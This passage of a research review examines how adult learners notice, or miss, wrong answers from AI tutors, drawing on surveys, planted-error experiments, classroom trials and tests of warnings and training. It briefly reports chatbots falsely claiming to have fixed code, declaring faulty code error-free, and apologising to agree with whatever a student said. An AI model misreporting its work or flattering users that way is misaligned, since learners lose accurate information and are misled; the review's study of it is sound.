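AI use also varies by region. The Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026) covered 27,284 students in 35 countries. Overall, 88% had used AI in their learning, but that figure is a poor guide to the US and Canada, where 65% had. Latin America, at 92%, was the only region above the overall figure, so its students must count heavily toward it.

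The questions about doubt vary even more. They cover worries, deterrents and unwillingness to trust, and a person can have one of these without the others. For example, someone may worry about accuracy and still trust an answer. The Melbourne question about trust covered AI systems in society, so it is a poor guide to whether a student would believe a chatbot's explanation of photosynthesis.

This helps explain trends that seem contradictory. The share of UK undergraduates who said false results made them less likely to use AI fell from 51% to 35% in a year, but concern about accuracy grew in Chegg's surveys in recent years. In the 17 countries where Gillespie and colleagues had comparable data, trust in AI tended to fall between late 2022 and late 2024, while the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%.

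Fewer people being put off by errors does not necessarily mean that trust has risen. Students may have found that newer models make fewer mistakes, or they may have got used to the mistakes. The share deterred by fear of being accused of cheating also fell, from 53% to 42%, so some of the change may have nothing to do with accuracy. The share who had no reservations and were fully comfortable with AI tools rose only from 4% to 5%.

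Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026) is a news story about the King's College London survey. Its headline can make it harder to see that the 85% of students who reported problems include those who found the text bland or the tone wrong. Factual errors affected 37% and made-up sources, quotes or statistics 31%, so between 37% and 68% encountered at least one of these.

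The Digital Education Council goes further beyond its data when it reports that 43% of students in the US and Canada would support a ban on AI. Those students strongly disagreed with the statement "I would be disappointed if AI is prohibited in my institution". A student who doesn't use AI might disagree because a ban wouldn't matter to them, without wanting one.

### Self-reported checking

Surveys about checking AI answers depend on people's memories and on their honesty about a habit they probably think they should have. The King's College London survey suggests that people judge themselves generously. Half the members of the public in the survey were asked how AI affects people's ability to think for themselves, and 60% said it was making that ability worse. The other half were asked about their own ability, and only 27% said the same. If people are as generous about their own checking,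 the true share of students who usually or always check is below 43%.

Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as a check. The researchers gave the example of looking at original sources or references, but some respondents may have counted asking the same chatbot a second question, or quickly reading the answer to see whether it made sense.

Even if learners report honestly and accurately how often they check a tutor's answers, this doesn't tell us what share of the errors they catch. Someone who checks half of all answers will catch most of the errors if they are good at picking the doubtful ones, but half at most if they pick no better than chance. If they check only answers that look odd, they may catch almost none of the fluent, plausible mistakes.

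### Who is left out, and who pays

Hyland surveyed only people who used AI for work. That suits a study of how people use AI, but it leaves out anyone who gave up on it, so the survey can't show whether distrust keeps people away. The checking questions from King's College London have the same limit, because they left out 378 of the 1,215 workers, some of whom may avoid AI because they don't trust it. Infrequent users in the Jobs for the Future survey cited lack of trust about as often as lack of value (54%) and a preference for traditional learning (53%).

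People's use of tools they distrust seems puzzling partly because researchers survey users. Those samples leave out people who stopped using the tools because they distrusted them.

Several sponsors also sell education products or services. Instructure, an education technology company, found that 90% of college students used AI in class at least occasionally. *90% of students use AI in the classroom, Instructure poll finds* (Spitalniak, 2026) reports that two-thirds of students and instructors were concerned about AI's accuracy. Chegg, a tutoring company, found that students wanted AI made for academic needs and more human involvement in the answers, which it is well placed to provide. Kortext sponsors Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, which gives it as an example of a tool for summarising textbooks.

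Sponsors can influence a survey through the questions they choose and the results they put first, but its figures can still be sound. KPMG helped fund the Melbourne study, but the university's team ran and reported it independently. The study's figure for unevaluated output is unflattering to the companies that KPMG advises.

The sponsor's interest is easier to see in Hyland's report. One of its main findings is that 48% of workers had either enrolled in formal training or seriously considered it after exploring a topic with AI. Further down, the report says that 12% had actually enrolled in a course or certification.

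## What wrong answers do to learning

Accepting a wrong answer harms a learner only if it changes what they can do afterwards. To measure that change, some researchers have planted errors in an AI tutor's answers, so that they know which answers are wrong and can compare people who received them with people who did not.

### Planted errors in a statistics course

*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about adults. The researchers put an introductory statistics chatbot in an online learning site similar to Coursera and programmed it to make a specific factual error about the topic a learner was studying. The 177 participants included college students and other adult learners.

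Participants worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot as much or as little as they liked. They also had an online textbook and could search the web. A button under each reply let them report a problem with it, and the researchers offered a small bonus for doing so.

According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an article from the university where Li works, participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who encountered none. Taking the middle of each range, the errors cut the share of right answers by more than half.

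Some people may have noticed an error without reporting it, so the true detection rate could be higher than 15%. The scores suggest a rough ceiling of 44%, assuming that people who noticed an error then did as well as the error-free group (63%). If everyone who missed an error got the problem wrong, an average of 27.5% would mean that about 44% of learners had noticed (0.44 × 63% ≈ 28%). If some of them still got it right, the share who noticed must be lower. On these assumptions, most learners missed the errors.

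Li and colleagues describe their study as quasi-experimental, meaning that learners did not encounter errors purely by chance. For example, learners who asked more questions may have encountered more errors, and they may already have been struggling. The researchers used statistical methods to adjust for such differences. These differences could explain part of the 35-percentage-point gap, but probably not all of it.

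Undetected errors also lowered participants' self-efficacy, their belief that they could succeed at the subject. A learner who follows a tutor's wrong advice and then fails the practice problems may conclude that they are bad at statistics. An adult who has returned to education after doing badly at school might be especially likely to conclude this.

### Why learners missed the errors

Many participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. A beginner may know nothing that could conflict with the error, or may hold the same wrong belief. For example, people commonly misunderstand a p-value of 0.03 to mean there is a 3% chance that a result is due to luck. If a learner believes this, a chatbot that makes the same mistake will seem to confirm it.

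Other participants assumed that the chatbot knew better, especially when the topic was new to them. Li told Stevens News that a chatbot's confident tone encourages this assumption. Participants with less trust in the chatbot correctly reported its errors more often. Similarly, the Melbourne study found that employees who trusted AI more were less critical of its output. Neither study shows that distrust itself made people more careful.

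Li, Song and colleagues (2026) also blame mental overload and a preference for short-term gains in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, a follow-up that tested changes to the wording and length of the chatbot's replies. Someone who wants to finish a set of practice problems gains nothing immediate from checking the textbook when the reply already looks complete.

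Participants could use the textbook and web search and were offered a bonus for finding mistakes, but they still missed most errors. Adults studying alone usually have a textbook and web search but no bonus, so they may check less than the participants did.

### How many errors learners notice

Learners caught far more planted errors in a different kind of task. *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen* (2026) reports an experiment on AI-assisted student writing, in which 639 participants caught an average of 54% of 12 planted errors. The errors were four invented citations, four logical fallacies and four conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. Participants worked under four conditions. The most successful group caught 61%, and the other three caught between 51% and 53%.

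The researchers also accounted for false alarms, because otherwise a person who marked every sentence as wrong would appear to have caught every error.

The table compares these figures with the earlier study of digital logic answers, whose errors came from the models themselves. The last column applies each detection rate to a tutor that gets 10 answers wrong over a term.

| Study | Who took part | What counted as noticing | Detection rate | Wrong answers accepted, out of 10 |
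|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 177 college students and other adults | Reporting the error | About 15% | 8.5 |
| Thota and colleagues | 24 undergraduates | Not marking the wrong answer as correct | 32% | 6.8 |
| *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen* | 639 participants | Catching the planted error | 54% | 4.6 |

The participants in the writing study were not necessarily more careful. A reader can notice, by reading closely, that a conclusion does not follow from its evidence, and can look up a citation to see whether it exists. Someone just learning a statistical rule has no such clue that the rule is stated wrongly. Even so, participants in the writing study missed nearly half the errors.

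### Maths feedback that was half wrong or all wrong

Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues found something quite different in *When LLMs Hallucinate*. They randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, and each learner worked on 12 maths problems covering three learning objectives. One group received accurate feedback written by a language model, another received feedback that was wrong on half the problems, a third received feedback that was wrong on all of them, and the fourth received no feedback. Two members of the team, Bhandari and Pardos, also tested ChatGPT's worked solutions in the algebra study.

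The researchers measured learning with two questions per lesson, which learners answered before and after the lesson. As expected, learners with fully accurate feedback improved significantly more than those with no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong did too, but they also spent longer on the task and reported more confusion than learners with no feedback.

Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors, spent more time on the feedback and so thought harder about the maths. Learners who received more wrong feedback rated it as less accurate, which supports the idea that many noticed the errors. However, the researchers did not randomly assign extra time or effort, so the experiment cannot confirm that thinking harder produced the gains.

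The group with half-wrong feedback did not improve significantly, although it received six accurate pieces of feedback and the all-wrong group received none. Feedback that is always wrong may be easier to handle, because a learner who becomes suspicious can reject all of it. When only half is wrong, the learner has to judge the feedback on each problem to use the accurate half without accepting the errors.

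That explanation is speculative. With about 63 people in each group, the half-wrong group may have fallen short of a significant gain by chance, and the summary reports no significant difference between it and the all-wrong group. But of the three kinds of feedback, the mixture of right and wrong most resembles a real tutor's. Real tutors are wrong much less than half the time, which probably makes each error harder to suspect, because a learner who has seen 20 right answers in a row has little reason to doubt the next.

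The researchers' summary of the study describes the participants only as "learners", so it is unclear whether they were adults. The researchers also contradict themselves about how useful people found the feedback. They first report that learners who received only wrong feedback found it more useful than the other groups did, but later that perceived usefulness fell as errors increased. The later statement fits better with the finding that people rated the wrong feedback as less accurate, but the contradiction makes both statements unreliable.

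### Wrong explanations from 2023

The earliest of these experiments dates from ChatGPT's first year, when chatbots often got school maths wrong. In *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), participants practised high-school-level problems with different kinds of help, then answered new, similar questions with no help. The abstract does not give the participants' ages.

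In the first experiment, participants who read a language model's explanations learned more than those who saw only the correct answers. The benefit was largest for people who had tried the problem before reading the explanation. In the second experiment, participants who read explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers learned less than those who read correct explanations, but more than those who saw only the correct answer.

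An explanation can reach a wrong answer and still teach the right method. Suppose a learner asks what £1,000 becomes after two years at 5% compound interest. The correct answer is £1,102.50. If a tutor explains that you multiply by 1.05 twice but then gives £1,105, the learner can still use the method to solve the next problem. If the tutor instead adds 5% of the original sum each year, it gets £1,100, which is equally close to the correct answer, but the learner picks up a method that will give a wrong answer on the next problem too.

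Kumar and colleagues conclude only that "certain types of errors" may do less damage than people had thought. It would be a mistake to extend that conclusion to the factual errors in the statistics course.

### Why the results differ

| | Li and colleagues | Steinbach and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Specific facts in statistics | Half or all of the feedback on maths problems | Arithmetic errors and wrong final answers in maths explanations |
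| Comparison | Learners who met no errors | Accurate feedback, or none | Correct explanations, or the correct answer alone |
| Measure of learning | Practice problems during the session | The same questions before and after | New questions without help |
| Effect of errors | Scores fell by more than half | All-wrong feedback beat no feedback | Wrong explanations beat answers alone |

*Visible errors.* Learners whose maths feedback was always wrong had 12 chances to become suspicious, and they rated the feedback as inaccurate. Those who knew more maths at the start were better at recognising that it was wrong. In the statistics course, few learners reported the errors, which were plausible statements about unfamiliar material in a chatbot's fluent replies.

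A visible error does not always help learners. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student whose program kept producing an error message while the chatbot kept saying it had fixed the problem. The student could not understand the message and had no guidance about the underlying mistake. Another student asked for help with faulty code from an exercise. After several failed attempts, the chatbot said that the code had no errors and that the exercise therefore had no solution. The researchers warn that learners may come to blame the task when the chatbot is at fault.

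Learners who work out their own answer first can compare it with the tutor's, and if the two disagree, they have a reason to look again. Feedback normally follows an attempt, which may have helped learners in the maths study to spot the errors. In the statistics course, participants could ask the chatbot before they had tried the problem. Kumar and colleagues found that trying first increased the benefit of explanations in general, but it is only an inference that it also protects learners from wrong ones.

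Li and colleagues' statistics study compared a tutor that made errors with the same tutor without them. Steinbach and colleagues also tested whether a tutor with errors is better than no tutor. Their results are compatible, because a tutor can be much worse than a perfect one and still be better than none. To find out whether its faulty tutor was better than none, the statistics study would need a group with only the textbook and web search. If that group had scored 40%, the faulty tutor would have been worse than no tutor, but if it had scored 20%, the faulty tutor would have helped.

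*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) reports an online experiment with learners who knew little about the subject. After a mistake, some saw only the correct answer and others saw a prewritten explanation of it. Learners rated the explanations as more effective but did not reliably learn more from them. The researchers suggest that beginners may not know enough to follow a detailed explanation. This conflicts with Kumar and colleagues' first experiment, where learners did learn more from explanations than from answers alone, so the benefit of an explanation, right or wrong, depends partly on the learner.

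In the same experiment, a language model tutored learners by asking questions after each mistake to guide them towards the right answer. Learners corrected 64% of their errors this way, and 89% of those who made a mistake corrected at least one. The researchers attribute this to the tutor being part of the feedback, whereas earlier tutors were often optional and placed at the side of the page.

*When learning was measured.* Scores on practice problems show how an error affects learners while they are still working with the tutor, but not whether they will still believe it a month later. A lecturer or an exam may correct the error, or it may lead to further mistakes. When a study repeats the same questions, as Steinbach and colleagues did, people can also score well because they remember them. Kumar and colleagues used new questions, which better test whether someone has learned a method.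 Steinbach and colleagues call for research on long-term effects, which planted-error experiments have so far hardly examined.

### Wrong answers or ready-made answers

An AI tutor can also harm learning by giving a right answer too soon, because the learner then skips the work they would have learned from. Trials that compare learners with and without a chatbot measure this harm together with the harm from wrong answers, so readers can easily blame errors for the whole effect.

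The best-known trial of this kind studied school pupils. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. It included nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Teachers first revised a maths topic with the whole class. The pupils then practised with a plain version of ChatGPT, a version set up as a tutor, or no technology, and afterwards took a test without help. The researchers randomly assigned each classroom to one kind of practice and repeated the cycle for four topics in 90-minute sessions.

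The results come from The Hechinger Report's *Does AI actually help students learn?* In the table, 100 represents the scores of pupils who practised with no technology.

| Type of practice | Practice problems solved | Score on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| No technology | 100 | 100 |
| Plain ChatGPT | 148 | 83 |
| ChatGPT set up as a tutor | 227 | About 100 |

Plain ChatGPT answered only half the maths problems correctly, using a wrong method on 42% and making an arithmetic error on 8%. Pupils who used it still solved 48% more practice problems than those who worked alone. This could happen if pupils found the problems hard and copied the answers. For example, a pupil who can solve a third of the problems alone would get about half right by copying ChatGPT, a gain of 50%, without learning anything.

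Errors and ready-made answers should affect scores differently. When learners in the statistics course followed wrong answers, their practice scores fell. When pupils copy answers that are right more often than their own, their practice scores rise but their later test scores fall, as happened in the Turkish results. The pupils' messages also suggest copying, since they often simply asked for the answer. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's publication, that she worries about people using these tools "as a crutch" and never building basic skills.

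Errors may still have contributed to the lower test scores, because a pupil who studied a wrong method could have used it in the test, but the trial did not measure how much. The tutor version gave hints without revealing the answer, but the researchers had also supplied it with the correct solutions, so it made far fewer errors than the plain version. Its pupils did not have lower test scores, and either the hints or the greater accuracy could explain that. Separating the two effects would take a trial with four chatbots, which would give accurate answers, flawed answers, accurate hints and flawed hints respectively.

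However, accuracy was not enough to produce a gain. Pupils with the tutor version solved more than twice as many practice problems as those who worked alone, but did no better on the test. They believed they had done significantly better. Plain ChatGPT made pupils learn less, but they did not think it had. A working adult who judges a course by how smoothly the exercises go could make the same mistake, though the evidence here is from teenagers.

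### A university trial with few users

The Turkish trial lasted four sessions, while Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, followed adults for a whole term. In autumn 2025, 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland took courses with 30 instructors in subjects including science, social science, the humanities and education. The researchers randomly chose 15 of the instructors to receive an AI assistant for their classes, as Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results*. The university wanted to know how the assistant worked before offering it to all 40,000 students.

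The assistant was a grounded tutor that ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials the instructor had chosen. Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course with and without it.

| Outcome | Effect of access to the assistant, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 |
| Pages viewed on the course site | −0.37 |
| Days active on the course site | −0.51 |
| Participation in online activities | −0.90 |

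A standard deviation measures how widely students' results are spread. A fall of 0.37 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Some of the drop in page views is harmless, because students could ask the assistant about a deadline without opening the course site. The drop in participation is more worrying, because that measure covers discussion posts, assignments and quizzes.

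Few students used the assistant, so the results may not mean that it taught them badly or did their work for them. According to the paper's own figures, quoted by Bartanen (2026) in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, only about 15% of students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. Most of the use was in one or two science and technology courses.

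If the assistant affected only the students who used it, an average fall of 0.37 standard deviations across all students would mean that each user fell by about 2.5 (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. A few questions to a chatbot could hardly do that much damage. The 15% covers all the courses in the trial, so the share may differ in the sections that produced the 0.37, but it would have to be several times higher to make the effect per user believable.

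About 85% of the students never received an answer from the assistant, so neither wrong answers nor ready-made ones can explain most of the lower grades. Bartanen argues that the findings are not credible as an effect of the tool, and that any real effect must have reached students in some other way. For instance, instructors with the assistant may have run their courses differently.

Chance could also explain the fall. The researchers assigned instructors, not students, to the two groups, so the trial compares 15 instructors with 15 others. If a few instructors with the assistant happened to mark more strictly or have weaker classes, that group's average would be lower. The fall across all courses was 0.29, which was not statistically significant.

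About 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. Users were more likely than non-users in the same classes to report asking their instructors fewer questions and sending them fewer messages. The assistant may have replaced the people most able to correct a misunderstanding, or students who already avoided their instructors may have been more willing to try it.

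The assistant gave direct answers by default. It also had a tutoring mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two instructors had this mode on at the end of the term. The trial therefore tested the effect of offering students a course chatbot, and it provides very little evidence about what happens to adults who study with an AI tutor regularly.

### Who is hurt most

In the statistics course, people with little experience of chatbots and people whose first language was not English were less likely to report errors. Two other groups, women and participants who knew less about statistics, had larger drops in their practice scores when they met errors.

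A group's scores depend on both how many errors its members miss and what else they know. A learner with some background in statistics might accept a wrong definition and still solve a problem using a half-remembered method, while a beginner has only the definition to work from. This might explain the effect of prior knowledge, but the reason for the difference between women and men is unclear. With 177 participants in total, the smaller group in each comparison had a few dozen people or fewer, so other studies would need to find the same differences before course designers relied on them.

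The maths study only partly supports this. Learners who knew more at the start were better at recognising wrong feedback, but prior knowledge made no significant difference to how much the feedback affected their learning. The feedback that was always wrong may have been so obviously wrong that beginners distrusted it too.

At Maryland, students who were the first in their family to go to university lost more than twice as much in their final grades as other students. Since so few students opened the assistant, its answers cannot be the main cause of this gap. The gap may show that these students are hurt most when something else about a course gets worse. Liu and colleagues found little evidence of unequal effects between other groups. Students with lower school grades generally used the assistant more than those with the highest grades, and Hispanic students used it more than white students,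 so those groups would have seen any errors more often.

Together with the statistics results, this is a warning for adult education, where many people study in a second language or return to a subject after decades. These adults resemble the participants who reported the fewest errors and lost the most marks, though no planted-error experiment has studied them separately. Li's dissertation recommends that institutions assess how flawed AI material affects learners before introducing it.

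Li also suggests keeping the chatbot out of the first lessons on a topic and bringing it in later, when students know the basics and are preparing for a test. An instructor can arrange that for a class, but an adult learning alone would have to avoid the chatbot when a new topic is most confusing, which is when many people turn to it.

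## What makes learners check or trust more wisely

Researchers have tried to change how learners treat an AI tutor's answers by shortening its replies, adding warnings or expressions of doubt, limiting it to vetted sources, and training the learners themselves. Each approach can help in one way and harm in another. For example, a learner who becomes suspicious of everything will accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones. Many studies measure only one of these outcomes.

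### Shorter replies and stated uncertainty

Li and colleagues ran a statistics experiment in which learners missed most of the planted errors. They then tried two changes to a study chatbot, either making its replies shorter or having it express uncertainty in every reply, whether the reply was right or wrong.

Learners who received shorter replies were better at detecting errors that contained a logical fallacy, but they did not consult other resources more often. Faulty reasoning is probably easier to notice in two sentences than in six paragraphs. But a wrong definition looks just as plausible in a short reply, and learners still need another source to catch it.

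Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from the chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's expressions of uncertainty need to be more credible, and that learners need to stay engaged with the material even when they stop using the chatbot.

A tutor that hedges every answer does not help learners choose what to check. Suppose it gets 10 of 200 answers wrong. If it hedges all 200, a hedged answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, which is the tutor's overall error rate. If it hedges 6 of the wrong answers and 19 of the right ones, 24% of the hedged answers are wrong, compared with about 2% of the rest. The learner can then catch 6 of the 10 errors by checking 25 answers.

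Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a selective signal of this kind along with two other remedies. They recruited 400 US adults online, with an average age of 43.5, who were not studying the subjects. Each person answered two difficult LSAT logic questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. About half of the LSAT advice was wrong. The advice came in one of four forms:

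- *Plain advice* gave an answer and an explanation.
- *Advice with a reminder* ended with a sentence asking the reader to verify it.
- *Highlighted advice* marked in red or pink the words to which the model had given a low probability.
- *Advice with the answer withheld* argued for an answer without stating it.

The table shows what people did on the LSAT questions when the advice contradicted their first answer.

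| Form of advice | Accepted wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| With a reminder | 44% | 29% |
| Highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Answer withheld | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting clearly reduced the share of wrong advice that people accepted, and so did withholding the answer. People in these groups also rejected more correct advice, though those increases could be due to chance.

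Highlighting has a basic weakness, because a model's probability for a word is not its probability that the statement is true. When "car" and "vehicle" would both fit, a model may give either word a low probability even though the sentence is correct. People who saw highlighted advice also rated it as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw plain advice did.

When advice on the jar questions withheld the answer, people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. They moved their estimate towards good advice of this kind in 67% of cases, compared with 91% for plain advice, perhaps because the calculation didn't seem worth the effort. A learner at the end of a long shift might also skip the remaining work when a tutor gives only hints.

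### Warnings that the tutor can be wrong

The reminder gave the best results on the LSAT questions. With it, people accepted less wrong advice and appeared to reject less right advice too. It was the only remedy that significantly improved the balance between these two errors on these questions, and no remedy improved it on the jar questions. Across all four groups, people gained more confidence after a bad decision about the advice than after a good one. But with the reminder, people who switched to wrong advice gained less confidence than those who switched to right advice.

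A randomized trial with medical students found no such benefit from a warning. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 fourth-year students read three short cases and chose between two possible diagnoses for each. After each choice, they saw feedback under ChatGPT's name that explained why the other diagnosis was correct. Some students also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

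Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The trial was too small to rule out a real effect, and the warning could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those warned explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those not warned, but that difference could also be due to chance.

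The trial measured whether students took advice, not whether they judged it well. The researchers wrote symptoms of both diagnoses into every case, so neither answer was clearly wrong, and a student who ignored ChatGPT was not necessarily catching an error.

*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, by Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, reports that a warning changed behaviour, though among schoolchildren rather than adults. In autumn 2025, 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 in Tokyo practised pairs of linear equations with a tutor shown as a cartoon fox called Maddox. A message appeared three times. It told some pupils that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance, and told the others only to read his messages carefully.

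The warned pupils asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others, but made about as many errors and took about as long. Maddox was never wrong, because the researchers had written all his hints in advance. Class cancellations kept many pupils from taking the final test, so the experiment produced no result on learning.

The two findings are compatible, partly because the outcomes differ so much. Asking for a hint takes a click, while changing a diagnosis means giving up an answer the student has already committed to. The medical students also gave ChatGPT's advice little weight from the start. On a scale where 0 means ignoring advice and 1 means adopting it fully, they averaged 0.15, half the average in earlier research on advice. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students' opinion of ChatGPT was already so low that a warning could hardly lower it. This would also explain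 why the reminder worked on the LSAT questions, where people who saw plain advice accepted more than half of the wrong answers and so had plenty of room to improve.

Asking for more hints does not necessarily mean checking more carefully. The warned pupils asked for more help from the same tutor that might have been wrong. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the pupils may have wanted to clarify doubtful guidance, or that the warning made them less sure of themselves. If a tutor did make errors, extra hints could expose a contradiction or add another mistake.

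A general warning that AI makes mistakes also gives most people no new information. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the US for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* and found high awareness that generative AI makes mistakes. Many said they checked its output, for example by comparing it with other online sources.

Repetition may weaken a warning further. Bo and colleagues point to "alarm fatigue", in which people learn to ignore alerts that are usually unfounded. Their participants saw the reminder only four times, but someone who studies with a chatbot every evening would see it thousands of times a year.

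Stronger warnings may not help. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, in which people classified images with help from an AI that became less accurate during the task. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

### Answers from vetted sources

A tutor grounded in course materials should make fewer errors, but learners may also check its answers less because they know where those answers come from. Dartmouth's *AI Can Deliver Personalized Learning at Scale, Study Shows* (2025) describes a study of 190 medical students who took a neuroscience course in 2023 or 2024. They could use NeuroBot TA, a chatbot that answers only from the course's textbooks, slides and clinical guidelines. According to Dartmouth, students "overwhelmingly" trusted this curated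 knowledge more than general chatbots.

The survey details in the article are weaker than that word suggests. Of the 143 students who completed the final survey, more than a quarter highlighted trust and reliability in their comments, and nearly half thought NeuroBot was a useful study aid. Students who didn't mention trust may still have trusted it, but comments don't measure how much. Thomas Thesen, who led the study, also taught the course and helped build the chatbot, so some students may have answered more favorably out of politeness. Stephen Downes, a Canadian commentator on online learning, noted that a Dartmouth publicist wrote the article. He doubted its claim that nobody had reported this kind of trust before.

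Dartmouth gives no accuracy figures for NeuroBot or for general chatbots, so its article does not show whether the extra trust was deserved. Extra trust can outweigh a gain in accuracy. In an invented example, a general chatbot gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and a wary learner notices half of the errors and accepts the other 5. A grounded tutor gets only 6 wrong, but the learner trusts it, notices just one error in ten, and accepts about 5.4, slightly more. If the grounded tutor got only 2 wrong, the learner would accept about 1.8, far fewer than with the chatbot, even though they checked less carefully.

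Students mainly used NeuroBot to check facts, especially before exams, so they were treating it as the final authority, with no other check on its mistakes. Thesen's team is now exploring a tutor that would cover more material and mark answers grounded in its sources as highly reliable. An accurate label would help, but a model can still misread a good source, and the label would give learners even less reason to open that source themselves.

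However, the narrow scope frustrated some students when NeuroBot could not help, and the researchers worry that this may push them towards general chatbots with less quality control. If a student then gets a guess from another chatbot, NeuroBot's refusal has not protected them.

### Teaching people to check

Few learners have had training in how to use AI tutors. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* (Almeshari, Asiri and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 435 students in Saudi Arabia with a median age of 21. Three-quarters acknowledged that language models might give inaccurate information, but only 18% had attended a workshop on them.

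Training can be as simple as a short text. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested one with 36 Estonian students aged 18 and 19 in their last year of school. About half read about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, while the others read only a general introduction. All the students then worked through eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Four of the recommendations were wrong.

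| | Accepted wrong answers | Rejected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 56% | 19% |
| Text about ChatGPT's workings and limits | 49% | 37% |

Students accepted fewer wrong answers, but that drop could easily be due to chance. They also rejected more right answers, and that rise was statistically significant. The text seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly so about its limitations. They had spent only about four minutes reading, and 36 students are too few for a firm conclusion.

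Even when students rejected a wrong answer, they usually did not find the right one. Across both groups, students rejected ChatGPT's wrong recommendation 69 times and then picked the right answer from the four remaining options 22 times, or 32%, when guessing would have given about 25%. Many evidently sensed that something was wrong but could not solve the puzzle themselves.

Practice may work better than reading. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, ran a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils discussed common faults in chatbot answers, then worked in groups to predict whether a question would get a good answer, test it and revise it. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question, and half of the suggestions left out important information.

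Pupils who attended the workshop used 52% of the chatbot's poor suggestions, compared with 67% for pupils who did not. When they used a poor suggestion, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct and scored modestly higher on the problems. They accepted good suggestions nearly as often as the other pupils, so they had not simply become more suspicious.

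The evidence is weaker than a randomized trial's because school timetables decided which classes attended the workshop, and 27 pupils who attended missed the test. The workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources, which an adult would need to do to catch an invented fact. The study also gives little evidence about whether the habit would last longer than two days.

Even long training does not fully protect professionals from AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers randomly gave some physicians error-free suggestions and others suggestions with serious planted errors. Those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had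 no untrained group, so it cannot show whether physicians without the course would have done even worse.

Training medical students has had a similarly limited effect, according to *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model*, which cites research by Waldock and colleagues. Even trained students were only 56% accurate at identifying AI errors.

Knowing the subject may help more than knowing about AI. Among the undergraduates who received flawed Python advice from Pitts and colleagues, those who knew more programming were better at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice (a correlation of 0.37). Students who enjoyed effortful thinking also did better, with a correlation of the same size. These correlations come from only 50 people, but they suggest that teaching the subject itself could help. That takes time, and beginners remain exposed to wrong answers in the meantime.

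Beginners can at least open the sources a tutor cites. The students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) mostly reported invented references and facts. The researchers think this is because such errors are easy to check, not because they are common. Arguing with the chatbot was a poor substitute for looking things up, because it sometimes repeated the error and sometimes apologised and appeared to accept whatever the student said.

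Exercises with planted mistakes could give learners practice with errors that they can't look up. Nagashima and colleagues cite research showing that people can understand a topic better if they study and correct wrong solutions as well as right ones. A course could use its AI tutor's real mistakes in these exercises. But learners doing the exercises know there is a mistake to find, which they don't know when they read an ordinary reply.

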